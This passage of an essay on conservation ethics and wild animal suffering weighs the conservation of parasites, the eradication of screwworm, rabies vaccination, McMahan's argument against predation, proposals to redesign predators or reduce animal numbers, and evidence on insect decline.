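For someone who wants less suffering whatever its cause, compassionate conservation can be worse than orthodox conservation. On the imaginary island, a compassionate conservationist leaves the rats in place, and 900,000 of them die over 30 years from hunger, cold, disease and fighting. An orthodox conservationist with no concern for rats kills them, which incidentally prevents nearly all of that suffering, along with whatever happiness the rats would have had. An advocate for wild animals might side with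 either, depending on how good a rat's life is and what the extra seabirds go through.

Sandler and Palmer cite Katz (2024) as evidence that some of the movement's supporters are starting to want to relieve natural suffering too. If so, they will find it harder to keep conservation's aims unchanged, because a duty to help the starving rat and the hunted fox would also apply to animals in every healthy ecosystem.

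## Conserving parasites or eradicating them

Healthy ecosystems are full of parasites, which live on or in other organisms and harm them by feeding on them. According to *Conservation of parasites* (Lymbery and Smit, 2023), parasites make up 30 to 50% of living species, and possibly more. Preserving every species would therefore mean keeping a great many lice, flukes and tapeworms, whereas reducing wild animal suffering requires asking which of these the animals would be better off without.

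A host that loses energy to parasites may grow slowly, have fewer young or die early. Many parasites spread faster when hosts are crowded, so they can stop a population from growing before it runs out of food. They also affect which animals get eaten. The tapeworm *Echinococcus granulosus* does little harm to wolves, but its larvae form cysts in deer and moose, making these animals easier for wolves to catch.

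Removing one parasite can help another. Lymbery and Smit describe an experiment in which white-footed mice treated for worms developed more infections with coccidia, single-celled gut parasites linked to weight loss and early death. In another experiment, yellow-necked mice treated for a worm picked up more ticks, which can carry encephalitis.

### Equal rights for parasites

At a conference dinner in 1990, the American biologist Donald Windsor heard conservationists discussing how to save animals and asked about equal rights for parasites. Most of the diners frowned, Windsor recalls in *EQUAL RIGHTS FOR PARASITES!* (2017). In a letter to *Nature* that year, he argued that if the goal is to conserve biological diversity, every species counts, however unattractive. "Equal rights for parasites" became the title of his 1995 editorial in *Conservation Biology*. He made an exception for medicine,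 and admits in *Equal Rights for Parasites* (1997) that he doesn't want any parasites in or on himself.

His letter mentioned the California condor, which had fewer than 30 birds left in the wild by 1982. Conservationists took the survivors into captivity to breed and apparently deloused them, which wiped out a louse that lived on no other bird. Lymbery and Smit know of no evidence that the louse harmed condors. The black-footed ferret lost its own louse in the same decade, when staff used insecticide to kill fleas that might carry plague. An ecocentrist should regret both losses, and keeping the condor louse would have done its hosts almost no harm.

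Many more parasites may disappear. Carlson, Burgio and colleagues (2017), in *Parasite biodiversity faces extinction and redistribution in a changing climate*, used records of where 457 parasite species live to predict how many would die out as the climate changes. They predicted that loss of suitable habitat would eliminate 5 to 10% of these species by 2070. When they added parasites that would die out along with their hosts, they estimated that up to 30% of parasitic worms are already committed to extinction. These figures are rough because biologists have not yet described most parasitic worms.

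*A global parasite conservation plan*, published by Carlson, Hopkins and colleagues in 2020, set twelve goals for the decade. The plan calls for biologists to survey parasites along with other wildlife, add them to lists of threatened species, and stop removing harmless ones from animals in captive breeding. Keepers of captive Tasmanian devils have already given up routine deworming to conserve the animals' parasites. But the plan excludes any parasite that may threaten human health or livelihoods, and most of those that threaten the survival of their host species. Carlson and colleagues welcome the campaign to make the Guinea worm extinct.

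In *Conservation of parasites*, Windsor (2021) accepts that parasites harm individual hosts but argues that they benefit host species by keeping ecosystems diverse. He compares them to taxes, which harm each taxpayer but benefit society, and concludes that people should mostly let wildlife diseases run their course. But taxpayers get roads and schools in return, while a fawn that dies of an infection gets nothing. A sentientist won't accept a benefit to the fawn's species as compensation, though she might accept a benefit to other deer if the infection spares them from starvation.

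### A fly that eats living animals

The New World screwworm is a much harder case for Windsor's position than a louse. The female, a fly about the size of a housefly, lays a batch of eggs, often 200 or more, in a body opening or at the edge of a wound. A tick bite or a newborn's navel is enough. The larvae burrow into the flesh and eat it for about a week, then drop to the ground to turn into adults. The open wound attracts more females. Infected animals can die of blood poisoning, and reports from human patients suggest that this death is slow and painful.

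Screwworm infests wild animals as well as cattle. In 2016 the fly reached the Florida Keys, where it led to the deaths of 135 Key deer, more than a tenth of this endangered subspecies. Officials eliminated the outbreak the following year, a result that both ecocentrists and sentientists could welcome.

They used the sterile insect technique, which works like this:

1. Factory workers raise larvae on a mixture that includes dried blood, and collect the pupae.
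2. They expose the pupae to radiation, which damages the genes in the flies' eggs and sperm but leaves the adults able to fly and mate.
3. Planes release the adults over the infested area in far greater numbers than the wild flies there.
4. A wild female normally mates only once. If she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch.
5. Crews keep releasing as many flies as before while the wild population shrinks, so sterile males make up a growing share of the males that each female meets.

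The American entomologist Edward Knipling worked out why this can be so effective. Let *N*ₜ be the number of wild males in generation *t*, with an equal number of wild females, and let *S* be the number of sterile males that crews release in each generation. If the wild flies would otherwise multiply by *R* in a generation, then

*N*ₜ₊₁ = *R* *N*ₜ × *N*ₜ/(*N*ₜ + *S*)

The fraction is the chance that a female mates with a fertile male. Suppose there are a million wild males, *R* is 5 and crews release 9 million sterile males each generation. The number of wild males falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and then to none. An insecticide that killed 90% of each generation would also halve the population at first, but it would continue at the same rate and take about 20 generations to eliminate the insects.

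According to the equation, the wild population shrinks only if *S* is more than (*R* − 1) times *N*, which in this example means more than four sterile males for each wild one. If an outbreak grows too large for the factories to maintain that ratio, releasing flies slows its growth but doesn't reverse it.

### Cleared, and back again

The technique eliminated screwworm from the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954. It then cleared the United States, which had its last outbreak of that era in 1982. It had cleared Mexico by 1991 and Central America as far as Panama by 2006. After that, planes released sterile flies over eastern Panama every week to stop screwworm from spreading back from South America, where it remains widespread.

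That barrier failed. Cases surged in Panama in 2023, spread north, and reached southern Mexico late in 2024. On 3 June 2026, American officials confirmed screwworm in a three-week-old south Texas calf with larvae around its navel, according to USDA APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*. By 16 November there had been 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 53 of them that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). No person is known to have caught it in the United States, but Mexico and Central America have reported more than 2,850 human cases.

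*New World screwworm in Texas* (Kite, 2026) reports that the first 15 American cases were all in domestic animals. This is probably because ranchers inspect their calves, but hardly anyone inspects wild fawns.

Too few sterile flies are available. In 2025 the factory in Panama could produce about 100 million a week, while a Mexican factory, now closed, could once produce 500 million. The government plans to breed and release more, but someone will have to maintain a barrier for as long as the fly survives in South America.

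### Making a species extinct on purpose

An alternative is to eliminate screwworm everywhere. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines when deliberately making a species extinct might be justified. Its 19 authors include philosophers, ecologists and a geneticist who works on screwworm.

They think standard sterile flies would probably cost too much to use across South America, but genetic changes could make the technique cheaper. In one modified strain, female larvae survive only if their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline, so factories can raise only males, which need less radiation and compete better for mates. Workers could also release modified males without sterilising them, so that their daughters die and their sons pass on the change. A gene drive would spread the change further, because nearly all offspring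 inherit it.

Most of the group found the case for eradicating screwworm compelling. The fly causes great suffering, its infestations are hard to treat, and it seems to do little that other species depend on, although few people have studied its role. Kaebnick and colleagues set out the main objection, that a species may have intrinsic value simply because it is a species, and that this value may be equal for all species. They also raise the possibility that people are willing to eradicate screwworm partly because parasites disgust them.

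The group was more cautious about the *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. Malaria's human toll gives a stronger reason to act than screwworm does, but people can stop the disease by eliminating the *Plasmodium* parasite that causes it. That would also be a deliberate extinction, but Kaebnick and colleagues think it is easier to justify. They also considered house mice and two species of rat, which genetic methods might one day remove from islands. For these rodents, they would accept only a negligible risk of losing the species worldwide.

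Kaebnick and colleagues require an extremely strong case for eradicating a species and confidence that other species will be safe, but they offer no formula for deciding. The mosquito example suggests that a less drastic method should be tried first if it would work. Economic interest alone would not be enough, according to The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*. Kaebnick and colleagues want local people, especially Indigenous peoples, to have the main say over local eradication, but think that people elsewhere also have a stake in whether a species survives.

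### Vaccinating foxes and raccoons

Conservationists rarely object when people remove rabies from wild animals. European governments used to fight fox rabies by shooting foxes and gassing their dens, but the survivors bred and other foxes moved in. In 1978 Swiss researchers put out chicken heads containing a vaccine instead. Later programmes dropped manufactured baits from planes. When a fox bites into a bait, a capsule bursts and the vaccine reaches the lining of its mouth and throat.

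Vaccine baits can eliminate rabies without reaching every fox. If each rabid fox would otherwise infect three others, the disease dies out once more than two thirds of foxes are immune. Switzerland had its last case of fox rabies in 1996 and Germany in 2006. In the United States, baits eliminated a strain that circulated in Texas coyotes. A belt of baited land from Maine to Alabama has largely kept raccoon rabies from spreading west, although the disease persists in the east.

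Programmes that vaccinate wild animals against rabies mainly protect people, pets and livestock. Conservationists have also vaccinated Ethiopian wolves, of which fewer than 500 adults remain, because an outbreak can kill most of the wolves in a valley. Neither goal requires concern for individual animals, but a vaccinated fox still avoids a horrible death. Rabies also survives in other animals, so these programmes don't require anyone to decide whether the virus is worth conserving.

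Fox numbers rose sharply in Switzerland and Germany as rabies disappeared. Rabies vaccination probably wasn't the only cause, since foxes also became more common in Britain, which had no fox rabies. The larger fox population carried more fox tapeworm, which can cause a dangerous liver disease in people. Alexander Schweiger and colleagues reported in 2007 that new human cases in Switzerland had risen from about 0.10 to 0.26 per 100,000 people a year. That is still very few cases, and rabies is a much worse disease, but the increase is a real harm.

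### Fewer infections, more starvation?

The largest known example of what happens when a disease disappears comes from the Serengeti. Rinderpest, a viral disease that arrived in Africa with imported cattle in the 1880s, used to kill many young wildebeest. Vets vaccinated the cattle around the park, and by the early 1960s the disease had vanished from the wildebeest. The herd grew from about 250,000 to more than 1.3 million by the late 1970s. A shortage of food then began to limit it, which explains the hunger that Mduma and colleagues found there. The larger herd also ate grass that would have fuelled fires, so trees spread, as Ricardo Holdo and colleagues showed in 2009.

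An invented herd shows what is at stake for the animals. Each year, every 100 animals have 40 young, and 10 of them die of causes such as accidents. A parasite, when present, kills another 15. Deaths from starvation rise with the size of the herd, reaching 30 per 100 when there are 1,000 animals. These are the yearly figures once births and deaths balance:

| | Parasite present | Parasite removed | Parasite removed and births limited |
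|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in the herd | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Births | 200 | 400 | 125 |
| Deaths from the parasite | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths from starvation | 75 | 300 | 75 |
| Other deaths | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Removing the parasite doubles the herd but quadruples the number that starve. If we count only these deaths, removal reduces suffering only when a death from the parasite is more than three times as bad as one from starvation. The everyday suffering of 500 extra animals weakens the case for removal, while the suffering of infected animals that survive strengthens it. Someone who also counts happiness might welcome the larger herd if the animals' lives are good enough to outweigh the extra starvation.

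Contraception could avoid this tradeoff. Keeping the herd at 500 would save 75 animals a year from the parasite without causing any more to starve. Hunters or predators could also limit the herd, although those deaths would count too. Many biologists think eradicating screwworm helped Texas deer multiply, but hunters there kill several hundred thousand deer a year, so more fawns would not necessarily lead to more starvation. A sentientist who supports eradication therefore needs a plan for the animals it saves, especially where only food would limit their numbers.

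### Which parasites would an ecocentrist spare?

An ecocentrist who supports eradicating screwworm needs a principle that doesn't also justify eradicating thousands of other parasites. Carlson and colleagues' plan excludes parasites that threaten human health and livelihoods, as screwworm plainly does. But this principle is based on human interests rather than the good of ecosystems, and it would have allowed ranchers to exterminate wolves. Brown, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *An interdisciplinary approach to improving conservation outcomes for parasites*, point out that conservationists champion many large carnivores that kill people and livestock.

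The plan's other exclusion, for parasites that endanger their host species, sounds more ecocentric. It would justify clearing screwworm from the Florida Keys, but the fly doesn't threaten most of its hosts with extinction. Brown and colleagues also find the exclusion contradictory, because the plan values parasites partly for controlling host numbers and driving evolution, often by killing hosts or making them sick. Lymbery and Smit reject the exclusion too, arguing that a parasite has the same intrinsic value as its host. They would manage both together as a threatened community.

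An ecocentrist might argue that screwworm can be eradicated because ecosystems work well without it. That may be true, but ecosystems also work without the condor louse, and probably without many of the rare plants on Catalina, so the same argument would leave those species unprotected too. Someone who protects only the species that ecosystems need is no longer protecting species for their own sake.

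Clearing screwworm from some places and keeping it in others is more consistent. That preserves the species, but it leaves Uruguayan ranchers with a fly that Americans spent decades getting rid of, which is hard to defend as fair. A captive colony would be fairer. It would satisfy an ecocentrist who wants no species lost, but not one who values parasitism as a natural process.

The most plausible principle is that extreme suffering can sometimes outweigh the value of a species, if the species has little ecological importance and nothing less drastic would work. This permits eradicating screwworm but spares the condor louse and, for now, the malaria mosquitoes. But it counts the suffering of wild animals as a reason to end a species, so it is no longer purely ecocentric. A sentientist can then ask whether it also justifies eradicating mange mites, which cause foxes to lose their fur and often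 die slowly, or any other parasite that does nearly as much harm. The ecocentrist can answer that those parasites matter more to their ecosystems, but she would have to show this for each one.

### The interests of the larvae

Sandler and Palmer report that some advocates for wild animals think people ought to eliminate screwworm if this doesn't cause more suffering elsewhere, including among the parasites themselves if they are sentient. One wound can contain hundreds of larvae. It is uncertain whether any insect can feel, but if the larvae can, they may enjoy their week of eating. A sentientist cannot dismiss that pleasure just because it comes from eating a deer alive.

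Yet the larvae's sentience could also strengthen the case for eradication. Screwworms have many offspring, so the argument from reproduction applies to them as it does to cod. Releasing sterile males also reduces the population by preventing eggs from hatching, which is gentler than poisoning larvae that have already begun to feed.

A factory that produces 100 million flies a week produces 5.2 billion a year, and a permanent barrier would need new flies every year. If flies can suffer, the people who maintain the barrier are breeding billions of animals that may have bad lives. Complete eradication would eventually make the factories unnecessary, so a sentientist who gives flies even a little weight has a reason to prefer it to a permanent barrier.

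## Ending predation, redesigning animals or emptying ecosystems

Eradicating screwworm would spare animals one of the worst deaths in nature, but they would still die of something else, often a predator, hunger or another disease. Someone who wants to end wild animal suffering, and not just ease it, has to change what animals eat and how many young they have. If that proves impossible, she has to consider whether there should be fewer animals.

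### The case against predation

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010), in *The Meat Eaters*, asked readers of the *New York Times* whether they would end predation if they could do so at little cost. He gave the full argument in *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015):

1. Predators cause their prey great suffering and deprive them of further life that could have been good.
2. Suffering is bad for the animal that feels it, whether a person, a lion or an accident causes it.
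3. Anyone who can prevent suffering has a reason to do so, although people have a stronger reason not to cause it.
4. People may one day be able to end predation without doing more harm than good.
5. So people have a reason to want predation to end, and to end it once they can do so safely.

McMahan reaches what he calls the heretical conclusion that people have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species. He defends this as a moral reason that other considerations could outweigh, not as a duty.

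The second part of the first premise depends on how good the prey's life is. A deer that escapes a wolf lives longer, which benefits it only if the rest of its life is worth living. If most small animals have lives that are bad overall, a predator that kills one quickly may spare it something worse. The argument is therefore strongest for large animals with long lives and much weaker for species that have many offspring.

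The obvious objection to the fourth premise, which Everett raises, is that prey would multiply without predators. McMahan thinks this is a strong reason not to act now. But he notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and he expects scientists to learn how to limit herbivore numbers by sterilising some of the animals. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts can be too pessimistic, but not that this problem can be solved.

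The size of the task depends on the species. Suppose a doe has eight fawns in her life, and two survive to breed. If half would survive without predators, contraceptives would have to prevent half of all births to keep the herd from growing. Doing this across a continent would be a huge job, but it is easy to imagine. The task is much harder for cod that lay a million eggs each. Even if people made each young cod 1,000 times more likely to survive, each female could lay only 1,000 eggs without the population growing, and 998 of those young would still die.

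McMahan also describes a choice people already face, whether to preserve the Siberian tiger. Only a few hundred remain, so he thinks losing them would hardly affect the region's ecology. Conservationists want to restore the tigers to much more of their former range, which would mean more animals dying in terror every year. His argument favours letting the tigers die out there, unless another predator would take their place. Wolves may well do so. Dale Miquelle and colleagues reported in 2005 that wolves became scarce in the Russian Far East where tigers recovered.

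### What a species is worth

McMahan accepts that a species may have value apart from its usefulness and its members' welfare, but he thinks suffering can outweigh that value. If a rare carnivore ate only people and lived near one remote village, almost nobody would ask the villagers to put up with it for the sake of the species. He argues that if human suffering can outweigh a species' value, animal suffering can too.

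An ecocentrist may reply that people matter more than deer. McMahan asks her to consider an orphaned baby who will never develop the mental abilities of a dog and has only months to live. Few people think this baby's pain matters less than an adult's, so lower mental abilities don't seem to make pain matter less. This supports taking a deer's pain seriously, although people who value human beings because they are human will not accept the comparison.

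McMahan also doubts that species are irreplaceable. If no new species can make up for the loss of an old one, then it would have been better if the earliest species had never died out, even though most later ones, perhaps including humans, would never have existed. An ecocentrist can answer that she values the natural turnover of species and objects only when people cause an extinction. She can also point out that his examples involve one species at a time. The loss of every predator would end a way of life that has shaped animals for hundreds of millions of years, which could be much worse than the sum of the separate losses.

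### Turning predators into plant-eaters

In 2009, the British philosopher David Pearce proposed changing predators' genes instead of letting the species disappear. Their descendants would lose the urge to hunt, and would live on meat grown from cells or eventually on plants. *Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which Pearce co-wrote, works out this plan in detail.

They point out that evolution has already turned some meat-eaters into plant-eaters. Giant pandas and *Triceratops* both descended from carnivores. Under their proposal, scientists would edit the genes that predators pass on, so that each generation ate more plants than the last and no living animal had to change. The descendants would need different teeth, jaws, guts and instincts. Until then, predators could chase prey-like robots that release cultured meat when caught.

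Bruers and colleagues compare this with four other ways to end the harm:

- *Killing predators* works fastest, but it deprives them of their lives and is hard to undo.
- *Sterilising them* is gentler, but it also ends the species.
- *Keeping them apart from prey* requires fences and a supply of meat for as long as the predators exist.
- *Making prey feel no pain* leaves them without a warning of injury. Pearce hopes to replace pain with degrees of pleasure, "a world filled with varying sizes of carrots, and no sticks".

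They think the public is most likely to accept redesign, because every predator's lineage would survive and people could probably turn the animals back into predators if the plan went wrong. People would have to control the fertility of herbivores, including the former predators. Bruers and colleagues suggest there is room for more herbivores, since land animals eat less than 20% of plant matter. But much of the rest is wood, and fungi, insects and other organisms already live on dead plant matter.

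This plan would preserve less of what an ecocentrist values than it seems. McMahan concedes that changing a carnivore so radically might amount to extinction. Wolves would still have descendants, but they would eat shrubs, and anyone who values predation as a natural process would lose it everywhere.

Bruers and colleagues offer a test for people who fear that reducing predation would increase suffering. They ask whether increasing predation would reduce it. Anyone who thinks both changes would be harmful must believe that the present amount of predation happens to be the best, which would be a strange coincidence because natural selection doesn't aim at welfare. However, a cautious critic may hold a weaker view, that she doesn't know which direction is better and expects any rapid change to cause harm of its own.

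### Animals with fewer young

Even if nothing ate them, most young cod would starve or die of disease. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen has therefore proposed using gene drives to spread lower fertility through species that have many offspring, so that they produce fewer young. One of his examples is a study of wall lizards in which 194 survived their first year but only 48 reached maturity.

Johannsen argues in *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics* (2022) that people have a collective duty to research and provide large-scale help for wild animals. He is not a utilitarian, because he thinks some acts are wrong even when they produce more welfare. But he also thinks duties to help don't depend on a special relationship with the victim. Bruers and colleagues add that he would allow genetic experiments on some animals if enough others stood to gain. Regan would not allow experiments on those grounds.

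Having many young also protects a species from bad years. The philosophers Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, warn that a species with fewer young could die out after a drought or an epidemic, and that its predators would go hungry. Johannsen proposes developing plants that predators can eat. Delon and Purves reply that predators would also need to lose the urge to hunt, and that the new plants might crowd out those the prey depend on. A cod with only four young would have to guard and feed them, so it would need a different body and different behaviour. Johannsen's and Pearce's plans therefore seem to depend on each other.

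### If lives are bad and nobody can improve them

Total welfare is the number of animals multiplied by their average welfare. If the average is negative and people can't change it, they can raise the total only by reducing the number of animals.

Some vegetarians refuse meat because they think farm animals would be better off never existing. *Consistent Vegetarianism and the Suffering of Wild Animals*, a 2015–16 Oxford prize essay, argues that these vegetarians should make reducing wild animal numbers a top priority if wild animals have even worse lives. Tomasik has argued that habitat loss generally reduces suffering, since a car park supports fewer mice and insects than a meadow. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he worries that the animal movement may create defenders of wilderness who cause more suffering than they prevent.

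Clearing a habitat hurts the animals that live there, so any net reduction in suffering takes time. Suppose the animals on one hectare have a combined welfare of −100 units a year, and clearing it causes 1,000 units of suffering. If nothing sentient replaces them, it takes ten years to offset that suffering. If there is only a 60% chance that their welfare is −100, and a 40% chance that it is +100, their expected welfare is −20 a year, and the expected time rises to 50 years. A field of crops also has its own mice and insects, so turning a forest into farmland may not reduce suffering at all.

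The strength of Tomasik's inference also depends on whether people will never be able to improve these lives or just can't do it yet. If they learn how in a century, animals might have lived well for thousands of years on the hectare that was cleared. The inference is therefore much stronger for someone who is sure that most lives are bad and will stay bad.

The table shows what follows for someone who wants the most happiness minus suffering, with or without a rule against killing.

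| Average life | Can people improve it? | Is killing wrong in itself? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Yes or no | Protect habitat and leave the animals alone |
| Good | Yes | Yes or no | Protect habitat and help the animals in it |
| Bad | Yes | Yes | Improve lives, and use contraceptives to limit numbers |
| Bad | Yes | No | Improve lives, and cull where that causes less suffering |
| Bad | No | Yes | Let numbers fall by using contraceptives and not restoring habitat |
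| Bad | No | No | Reduce numbers by the least painful means, including culling and clearing land |

Someone who wants only to reduce suffering falls in the bottom half of the table even if the average life is good, because she doesn't count the happiness that would disappear.

### Should anyone welcome the loss of wildlife?

The bottom rows imply that the recent loss of wild vertebrates was good news, which Sandler and Palmer regard as a possible *reductio*. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that wild animals' welfare is very poor, that nobody can do much about it, and that their welfare takes priority over environmental values.

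Advocates can reject any of the three assumptions. Browning and Veit doubt the first, Johannsen and Pearce reject the second, and anyone who also values species can reject the third. Even someone who accepts all three does not have to welcome the loss, because people caused much of it in painful ways and a decline in birds and fish may lead to more insects.

She could also accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. McMahan notes that critics treat ending predation as absurd too, and he gives such reactions little weight. He argues that most white people in the slave-owning American South saw nothing wrong with slavery, and that self-interest distorts people's beliefs about animals in a similar way. That is a reason to examine a reaction before relying on it, but not to ignore every reaction, because the belief that suffering is bad also rests on one.

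A similar objection is much older than the debate about wild animals. Negative utilitarians hold that people should minimise suffering and need not increase happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all human beings instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a negative utilitarian must conclude that the ruler should use it. Smart thought this would be wicked. Including animals strengthens the negative utilitarian case for using the weapon, since they suffer too.

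One reply is that no such weapon exists and any real attempt would probably fail, leaving injured survivors and a ruined world. That is a good reason not to try, but it doesn't explain why succeeding would be wrong.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson instead replies, in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), that ordinary utilitarianism has equally disturbing implications, so Smart's objection is no reason to prefer it. Suppose 1,000 deer each have a net welfare of 4, and people could painlessly replace them with 1,000 other animals that would each have a net welfare of 5. An ordinary utilitarian should make the exchange, and should also replace human beings if happier creatures could take their place. This reply defends negative utilitarians against ordinary utilitarians, but someone who believes in rights can reject both views.

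But a ban on killing would still allow people to empty the world of animals in other ways. McMahan imagines a chemical that makes every member of a species infertile and lengthens their lives. The species would go extinct without anyone killing its members, and its extinction would harm none of the animals alive. Anyone who objects to giving this chemical to every wild animal on Earth must think that future happy animals are worth having, or that wild species and ecosystems are. A sentientist who values happiness can give the first reason, but only an ecocentrist can give the second, at least if it means that species and ecosystems have value apart from anyone's experience.

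McMahan tests the ecocentrist's answer with another example. Someone moves all the sentient animals from a remote island to a place where they live just as well, and the island slowly becomes barren. He grants that this may be bad, but thinks a government should spend its money on sparing thousands of patients a short, intense pain during minor surgery rather than on restoring the island. Many ecocentrists could agree about one island and still think losing every forest and reef on Earth would be a catastrophe.

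### Can anyone predict the results?

Delon and Purves accept that suffering gives people a reason to intervene, but they object that nobody knows whether a large intervention would reduce suffering or increase it.

They rely on the idea of ecological resilience, which is how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts into a different state. A clear lake, for instance, can turn murky and stay that way. Ecosystems are more resilient when several species do the same job, because one can take over if another declines. Turning predators into plant-eaters leaves fewer species doing one of these jobs, and climate change makes the results even harder to predict. Nobody has ever made such a change, so scientists have no tested models of what would happen.

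If the effects are equally likely to be good or bad, uncertainty alone gives no reason against acting. Delon and Purves therefore add that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that redesigning animals would certainly damage the wildness that many people value. They admit that their argument also casts doubt on large conservation projects. They think other values, such as an ecosystem's resilience, can sometimes justify these projects whatever their effect on suffering, but a sentientist, who gives moral weight only to sentient beings, cannot justify them this way.

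Horta and Dayrón Terán replied in 2023 that advocates can recommend much more modest help, such as rescuing animals from extreme weather. They also noted that people already choose between ecosystems when they restore land or plant trees in a desert. These ecosystems contain different mixtures of species, so some may hold much less suffering than others. Graham (2025) argues that critics apply a stricter standard to wild animals than to other causes. Preventing birds from flying into windows has unknown effects on whatever those birds eat, but many projects that nobody calls intractable also have unknown effects. The point about consistency is fair, though it could also lead someone to doubt the other projects.

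The philosopher Tristan Katz accepts only part of this defence. In *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* (Katz, 2025), he argues that rescuing individuals seldom improves welfare overall, because the survivors compete with others for food. Neutering stray cats, by contrast, leaves more food for each cat. He concludes that effective help has to change whole populations, which Delon and Purves think is too risky.

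Katz's answer, which he also defends in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), is to give extra weight to changes that nobody can undo. He writes the value of an intervention as

*W* − λ*P*

where *W* is the expected gain in welfare, λ is the risk of an irreversible ecological change, and *P* is the future benefit that such a change would rule out. Suppose an intervention has an expected gain of 100 units, and an irreversible change would cost 500. At a 10% risk the intervention is worth 50 units, but at a 30% risk it is worth −50. Katz compares species to Lego pieces that people may need later to build ecosystems where animals live well. This gives even someone who values only welfare a reason to prevent most extinctions.

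By this standard he rejects eradicating most predators in the foreseeable future. He is more hopeful about:

- vaccinating animals against long, painful diseases, such as rabies and perhaps chronic wasting disease, which can take 15 to 34 months to kill a deer;
- eliminating parasites that hurt their hosts but have little ecological effect, such as the warble fly, whose larvae burrow under the skin of deer;
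- helping animals in cities, where most species also live elsewhere;
- testing bolder methods on islands or behind fences.

His formula is hard to use because nobody can assign a value to *P*. It also treats leaving nature alone as risk-free, although climate change and farming will cause irreversible losses whether or not anyone intervenes. Still, it separates plans that people can abandon from those they can't. For example, people can stop a vaccination programme that goes badly, but they cannot bring back an extinct predator.

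### What advocates want now

After McMahan's 2010 essay, two commenters suggested that people start eliminating predators right away. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), he replied that he lacked the empirical knowledge to judge. His essay had called any such attempt unwise given the state of science at the time.

Most advocates are just as cautious. Abraham Rowe, who co-founded Wild Animal Initiative, writes in *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* (2026) that nobody can yet be confident that large-scale work helps, because scientists can't predict the effects or measure them afterwards. Animal Ethics' *Strategic Considerations for Effective Wild Animal Suffering Work* recommends learning more about how to help animals and changing attitudes towards the problem. Bruers and colleagues want research into redesigning predators to begin, but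 would release the animals only once scientists were confident about the effects.

A conservationist can therefore support much of what advocates want to do now, including developing better vaccines and contraceptives and studying how young animals die. She has more reason to hesitate if she thinks this research will eventually make it possible to end predation. Sandler and Palmer doubt that advocates could end predation in small steps, because each step would probably harm some animals. They think the result would resemble a large zoo, with people limiting contact between species.

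## Insects: decline and suffering

Plans to end predation mostly concern large animals, but insects and other small invertebrates vastly outnumber them. Insect numbers have declined in many of the places where scientists monitor them. Conservationists find this alarming, but someone who thinks, as Tomasik does, that small animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment has a reason to welcome it.

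### How fast are insects declining?

The best-known evidence of insect decline comes from German nature reserves. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017), in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years*, analysed flying insects that an entomological society caught at 63 protected sites between 1989 and 2016. The society used Malaise traps, tent-like nets that funnel insects into a bottle of alcohol, and weighed each catch. The weight fell by 76% over the 27 years, and the midsummer weight fell by 82%. Changes in weather, land use and vegetation did not explain the fall.

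The society trapped at 37 of the sites for only one year each, because repeated trapping can harm the local insects. The trend therefore depends mostly on comparing different places in different years, so an unlucky choice of sites could have exaggerated it. But when Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues used the same methods in 21 German reserves in 2020 and 2021, they found that the biomass of flying insects had not recovered (*No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, 2024).

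Other places show smaller declines. *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* (van Klink, Bowler and colleagues, 2020) combined 166 long-term surveys from 41 countries. On average, land insects declined by about 9% a decade, which would amount to about 22% over the German study's 27 years. Freshwater insects increased by about 11% a decade. When van Klink and colleagues left out 14 unusual datasets, the estimated decline on land fell from 0.92% to 0.66% a year, and the estimated freshwater increase fell from 1.08% to 0.34% a year.

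Desquilbet (2020) found problems with the handling of 113 of the 166 surveys. Fifty-seven of them came from experiments, such as crop trials, and the analysis did not account for the experiments' effects on the insects. Many of the freshwater surveys also counted worms, molluscs or crustaceans. In one dataset, the analysis counted the number 101, a code for a missing value, as 101 insects. Gaume and Desquilbet (2024), in *InsectChange*, then reviewed the underlying database and found more than 500 errors, according to the University of Montpellier's *Insect Decline*. Van Klink acknowledged mistakes and promised a corrected version, according to Science Focus' *A massive insect study may have made a huge mistake*. The freshwater increase is now doubtful, but the decline on land has more support from other studies.

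Weather radar avoids some of these problems because it covers whole countries in the same way every day. Tielens, Stepanian and Kelly (2025), in *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects*, used 140 American radars to estimate how many insects were in the air at noon between 2012 and 2021. They found no overall decline. Numbers rose at 52% of sites and fell at 48%, with the falls concentrated where winters had warmed. British radars showed an average decline only among night-flying arthropods, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Variation in Aerial Arthropod Abundance Revealed by Weather Radars*. (Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, including insects, spiders and mites.)

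American butterflies did much worse, declining by 22% between 2000 and 2020, according to *Rapid butterfly declines across the United States during the 21st century* (2025), which draws on records of 12.6 million butterflies. Both results could be right. Most insects that radar detects by day are tiny, such as aphids and thrips, so a large increase in aphids could hide the loss of many butterflies.

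Estimates of insect decline also depend on the starting date. *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century* (Neff, Bollmann and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs where 811 species of butterflies and deadwood beetles have lived in Switzerland since 1930. The average number of butterfly species in a 5-kilometre square fell by 12%, with nearly all of the decline before the 1980s. Over the last four decades alone, it rose by 6.5%. The study counts species rather than individual insects, so it matters more to an ecocentrist than to a sentientist.

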